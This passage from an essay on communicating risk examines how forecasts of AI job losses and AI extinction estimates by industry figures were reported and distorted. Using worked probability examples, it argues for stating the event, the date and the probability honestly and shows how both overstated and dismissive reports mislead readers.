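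He also worries about a smaller harm that has already begun. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reported in August that its revised study found no widespread displacement, but that an employment gap it attributes to AI had widened to 19 percent for young workers. National figures can show little change while people at the start of their careers struggle to find work. According to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026), half of the 16 economists in a Wall Street Journal survey expected AI to cause no net change in jobs, while five expected losses and three expected growth. A forecast of no net change can also hide hardship, because millions of people could lose their jobs while millions of others find new ones.

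Brynjolfsson made the two positions harder to reconcile when he said in the interview that we can't just wait "for the tsunami to hit us". A listener who has just heard that unemployment will look normal in 2030 could reasonably wonder what he meant by a tsunami.

### Amodei's forecast and his own economist

In May 2025, Dario Amodei said AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. In July 2026, Peter McCrory, the head of economics at Amodei's company, Anthropic, wrote that he saw no significant effect of AI on the American labour market. Unemployment was 4.2 percent in June. It had not risen faster among workers whose jobs contain many tasks that users automate with Anthropic's AI, Claude, than among other workers. McCrory didn't expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably over the next year.

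The headline *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026) is premature. Amodei said "could", and his five-year forecast runs until May 2030. Suppose someone in May 2025 had given the forecast a 20 percent chance of coming true, spread evenly over the five years. After 14 quiet months, she should lower that to about 16 percent, and if the next 12 months are as quiet as McCrory expects, to about 12 percent. That is still above the 10 percent threshold for the official's cheaper programme.

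McCrory's comparison of occupations is stronger evidence than the low overall rate, because if AI were already replacing workers on a large scale, those in the most exposed occupations should have suffered first. Exposure is hard to measure, though. Torsten Slok, the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, compared five measures and found that they differed most for the jobs that seem most at risk, such as telemarketing and tax preparation. Unemployment figures may also miss a graduate who takes a job in a shop because no law firm is hiring.

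Amodei made his forecast hard to judge by giving no probability and changing his emphasis. In January 2026 he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". In May he suggested that when AI automates 90 percent of a job, people expand the remaining 10 percent and get far more done. In June he said lasting job losses might be an intrinsic property of the technology. He may have been responding to new evidence, but readers can't tell from these statements whether his estimate rose, fell or stayed the same.

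Others have changed the claims further. Acemoglu told Guggenheim that he found it unrealistic to expect AI to do 40 or 50 percent of entry-level jobs "within a couple of years". If he had the May 2025 forecast in mind, he changed "could" to "will" and shortened the timeline by up to three years. Acemoglu thought AI would definitely be able to do 10 percent of tasks or jobs within a decade. Guggenheim then summarised him as thinking "10 percent job displacement" was likely, although an employer may keep a worker whose job AI could do.

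### The September warnings

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned. He wrote that AI's own developers sincerely think it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade". Stanciuc (2026) explains in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate under competitive pressure, though not fake, because researchers who see the dangers carry on for fear that a rival will move faster.

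Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade" and wrote that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In another post, he said he thought the risk from present models was low, but he was worried about superintelligence that might arise once AI systems start improving themselves.

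Someone can consistently call current models safe and the next decade dangerous, just as a doctor can tell a smoker that his lungs are healthy today and that he has a substantial chance of cancer later. The right policy depends on which models pose the danger. If it came from present models, the remedy would be to withdraw them. Hubinger expects it to come from future ones, so there may still be time to decide whether and how to build them.

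His estimate was more complete than most because he named the event and the deadline and made clear that it was his own view. But "more than 10 percent" has no upper limit, so he could have meant 11 percent or 60. He also didn't state his assumptions about how governments and companies would respond, and GDN Online pointed out that he hadn't explained how AI would wipe people out.

### What the coverage changed

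Some outlets reported the estimate accurately. Fox LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* kept the lower limit and the deadline in its headline, and quoted the post about current models later in the article. Other outlets changed part of the estimate.

The headline of Maxwell (2026), *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, gives Hubinger's estimate as 10 percent, the lowest figure he could have meant. Maxwell's opening sentence keeps his point that current models pose a low risk, but adds the condition "without proper safeguards", which wasn't in his posts. A condition like that changes the number, because a 10 percent risk without safeguards is only a 5 percent risk overall if there is an even chance that companies will have safeguards that work perfectly.

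*10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon* (Chen, 2026) merges two people's claims in its headline. The 10 percent estimate was Hubinger's, and it covered "within the next decade", which means ten years. Coxon gave no percentage and said "by the end of the decade", which means about four years. The similar phrases probably caused the confusion. If a 10 percent risk were spread evenly over ten years, the risk by the end of 2030 would be only about 4.4 percent, less than half the headline's figure. The article itself attributes the estimate correctly.

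Reporting could also make the estimate sound smaller. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reported that researchers had acknowledged a "non-zero chance" of AI killing off humanity within a decade. A one-in-a-billion chance is also non-zero, so a reader who saw only that phrase could not tell that Hubinger's estimate was above one in ten.

The computer scientist Cal Newport went furthest, claiming in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* that Anthropic's staff regard their product as a weapon of mass destruction and "likely can't prevent" its accidental release. The word "likely" turns "more than 10 percent" into "more than 50 percent". "Threatened" also implies intent, whereas Hubinger was describing something he works to prevent.

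Newport makes a serious argument that the danger lies in one narrow kind of system, an AI agent that runs for days without supervision, with hacking tools and few restrictions. He says companies could stop developing such agents without losing much revenue. But he assumes that Hubinger probably had these agents in mind, and he doesn't quote the post in which Hubinger named future superintelligence as his concern. Newport doubts that such agents can become superintelligent, so the talk of a threat hides a disagreement between him and Hubinger about what AI will be able to do.

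Hubinger could have made the omission less likely by putting the alarming number and the reassurance about present models in the same post. Because he posted them separately, even people who copied the entire post containing the number left out the reassurance.

### How the public heard it

Coxon's post had over 150 million views within two days, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) attributes the shock partly to a difference in language. People inside an AI company may use a 10 percent p(doom) as shorthand for great uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while people outside compare it with the risks they accept from planes and medicines. The article gives the hypothetical example of Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

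The public's interpretation seems better. If Hubinger really gives extinction a chance above 10 percent, the expected loss is enormous however uncertain he feels, and alarm is a reasonable response. If he means only that he doesn't know, he should say so and leave out the number. The Boeing comparison is a less helpful guide to what to do, because passengers can get off a plane. Nobody can individually avoid the effects of superintelligence, so people have to act through governments and companies.

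Opinion polls from that autumn show widespread concern but can't show how much of it the warnings caused. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 percent of respondents were concerned about a potential threat to human survival and 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that concern had risen since 2023 from 42 to 61 percent among liberals but had barely changed among conservatives, from 45 to 44 percent. Anyone who wants to warn both groups should avoid making the danger sound like one party's cause.

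Some headlines also exaggerate poll results. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) described about two thirds of respondents in one poll as seeing a "moderate" risk. Two days later, Landymore (2026) reported on a Politico poll under the headline *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. People can see a risk without being terrified of it, or even giving it much thought. In a survey of 3,008 registered voters that ended in early June, 27 percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent of all those surveyed named AI among their two most important issues. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) overstates voters' indifference. A voter who puts the cost of living and health care first may still care about extinction, especially if she doubts that her vote will affect it.

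### Whether a warning can change minds

There is little direct evidence on what persuades people about AI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event in March. Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI could wipe out humanity, Greg Kestin raised questions and counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience then asked questions. Of about 180 people present, 89 answered the survey both before and after the event. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar catastrophe rose from 50 to 70 percent.

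This change is smaller than it sounds, because people chose among seven ranges and the median moved up by only one. The average rose by only about 6 percentage points, and 61 percent of people gave the same answer both times. The 15 people who knew little about the subject changed most. Nine of them raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

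The survey doesn't show that the same talk would persuade the general public. The audience had chosen to attend an evening event about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and some may have felt they ought to give a higher answer after hearing its co-author. The survey also had no comparison group that heard a sceptic, or that heard the case from someone who gave a 5 percent chance. Soares, who gave the talk, was also one of the two researchers.

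Even a clearer result would not show that the audience had become better informed. Before the event, the audience's median estimate was already ten times the 5 percent that AI researchers gave in 2023, though the question at Harvard assumed that nobody would restrain AI companies. If the researchers are roughly right, the talk moved people further from the truth. A good warning should lower estimates that are too high as well as raise those that are too low.

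### Hype or restraint

Critics have accused AI companies of using frightening predictions to advertise their products. In September, Anthropic was weeks away from a share sale that could value it at $2 trillion. Clark Center Forum's *AI Risks* (2026) mentions the cynical view that companies have an interest in making their technology sound powerful before investors buy in. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) adds the suspicion that established companies want regulations that would hold back new competitors.

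Coxon denied that the warning was a "marketing stunt" and wrote that many executives and senior researchers do the opposite, choosing sensible-sounding words for the press but expressing fear in private. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. Axios journalists who had spent months talking to dozens of people at AI companies wrote that their sources sounded increasingly frightened, but conceded that outsiders can't check such vague warnings.

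Both biases could exist at once, and a calculation shows how much the suspicion of hype should matter. Suppose the official initially gives a 10 percent chance that the danger is real. She expects employees to warn the public 80 percent of the time if it is real and 40 percent of the time if it isn't. After a warning, she should raise her estimate to about 18 percent. If she expects them to warn 80 percent of the time in either case, because fear is good for business, the warning isn't evidence either way and she should stay at 10 percent. Suspecting hype is therefore a reason to ignore the warning, but not a reason to lower her estimate.

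Hype alone doesn't seem to explain these warnings. Coxon said he was leaving the industry, and Hubinger announced that his employer had no plan for its central safety problem, which might deter investors as easily as attract them. The surveys of AI researchers are also a partial check, because respondents get no individual publicity. Their median of 5 percent is lower than Hubinger's estimate but far too high to come from companies' marketing alone.

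### Exaggerating in a good cause

Someone who sincerely wants to warn the public may still be tempted to exaggerate. If people treat "probably not" as "no", she might think an honest estimate of 20 percent will have no effect, and say "will" or "40 percent" instead. For example, if a minister halves every estimate she hears from campaigners, a campaigner who believes the chance is 20 percent could say 40, and the minister would then act on 20 percent.

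Exaggeration works only until the minister notices. If most campaigners double their estimates, she should learn to divide them by a larger number. Once she divides by four, she treats the campaigner's 40 percent as 10 percent and an honest colleague's 20 percent as 5 percent. The programme that costs 5 and prevents a loss of 50 has a threshold of 10 percent, so she turns it down when she hears the honest estimate, even though at a 20 percent chance it is worth twice its price.

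The exaggeration also does harm when the minister believes it. If she thought the chance was 40 percent, she would fund the version of the programme that costs 15, although at the true 20 percent it saves only 10 on average. She may take the money from flood defences or hospitals that the campaigner knows nothing about. By giving her a false number, he makes that choice for her without her knowledge, which is wrong even if he happens to choose well.

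A warning can be urgent without inflating the odds. "There may be a fire, so leave the building now" is honest and effective, because leaving is easy and staying could be fatal. The economists' letter combines "may" with "must act now" in the same way. By contrast, former US transportation secretary Buttigieg writes in *We Are Still Underreacting on AI* that people's experiences "will soon go through their biggest changes in generations", in less time than it takes to finish high school. He may be nearly certain of this, in which case he isn't exaggerating. But if he thinks the chance is one in five, he should write "could", and his case for preparing would still stand.

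A truthful statement doesn't always lead to a useful discussion. Furman meant it when he said he would choose today's AI over 20 staff at the Council of Economic Advisers. He may even have understated his case, since he later wrote that ten people with AI could do most of what the council's staff of about 35 did when he ran it. But he had picked the example to provoke a conversation, and he was angry with himself because it "closed off the conversation" instead. Some people responded by arguing that the head of the council would be easier to replace than the staff.

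His longer explanation is about the mix of tasks in a job. A junior economist mostly writes analyses on a computer, which AI can do, while the head of the council spends the day in meetings, briefings and hearings. The difference has nothing to do with who is cleverer or more deserving. He also thinks AI could now do 95 percent of his own first job at the council. People might have been more receptive if he had started with either point, but he would probably have got less attention.

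The same standard applies to reassurance. If executives hide their fears to sound sensible, as Coxon alleges, they mislead the public as much as a campaigner who claims double the estimated odds. An official who fears a panic and tells people not to worry also keeps them from deciding for themselves how to respond.

### One warning, three ways

Suppose an economist thinks there is a 20 percent chance that, if Congress passes no new laws, American employers will have half as many entry-level office jobs at the end of 2036 as they have now. So far she has seen only a modest effect from AI, mainly on young workers. She recommends wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who lose a job and have to take a lower-paid one. The program would take two years to set up.

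An overstated report of her view might read:

"AI will wipe out half of office jobs within ten years, a leading economist warns. Young people are already losing out, and Congress has no plan."

The word "will" turns a 20 percent chance into a certainty. Leaving out "entry-level" extends the forecast to people with decades of experience. The report also omits the assumption that Congress does nothing, so the losses look inevitable and readers see no reason to support a remedy. The second sentence is true, but it presents a modest effect on young workers as the start of the collapse.

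A dismissive report might read:

"AI isn't causing mass unemployment, and even a worried economist admits that a collapse in office work is unlikely. She can't rule it out, but people have predicted the end of work since the steam engine."

Every statement here is true, but "unlikely" leaves out the number, and readers may take it as a reason to do nothing. "Can't rule it out" has the same fault as "non-zero". The first clause uses figures from 2026 to answer a forecast about 2036. The steam engine is a reference class, but the report doesn't explain why it should count for more than what is new about AI. The report also no longer mentions wage insurance, so readers can't weigh its cost against the risk.

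An accurate report could have the headline "One-in-five chance AI halves entry-level office jobs by 2036, economist estimates", and continue:

"She thinks more than half of these jobs will probably survive, and AI has had little effect on overall employment so far. But if Congress passes no new laws, she sees about a 20 percent chance that half will be gone by the end of 2036. She wants Congress to create wage insurance now, because it would take two years to set up and would also help people in an ordinary recession. She would lower her estimate if employers started hiring more young office workers again."

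The headline gives the event, the date, the probability and the source of the estimate, yet it is shorter than the first sentence of the overstated report. The text describes the calm present and the risky future together, so that neither seems to refute the other. It also includes a remedy, the reasons not to wait, and the evidence to watch for.

An editor may still prefer the overstated report because more people would click on it. The economist can't prevent that, but she can put the probability, the event and the date in one short sentence, so that anyone who wants to quote only the alarming part has to cut the sentence.
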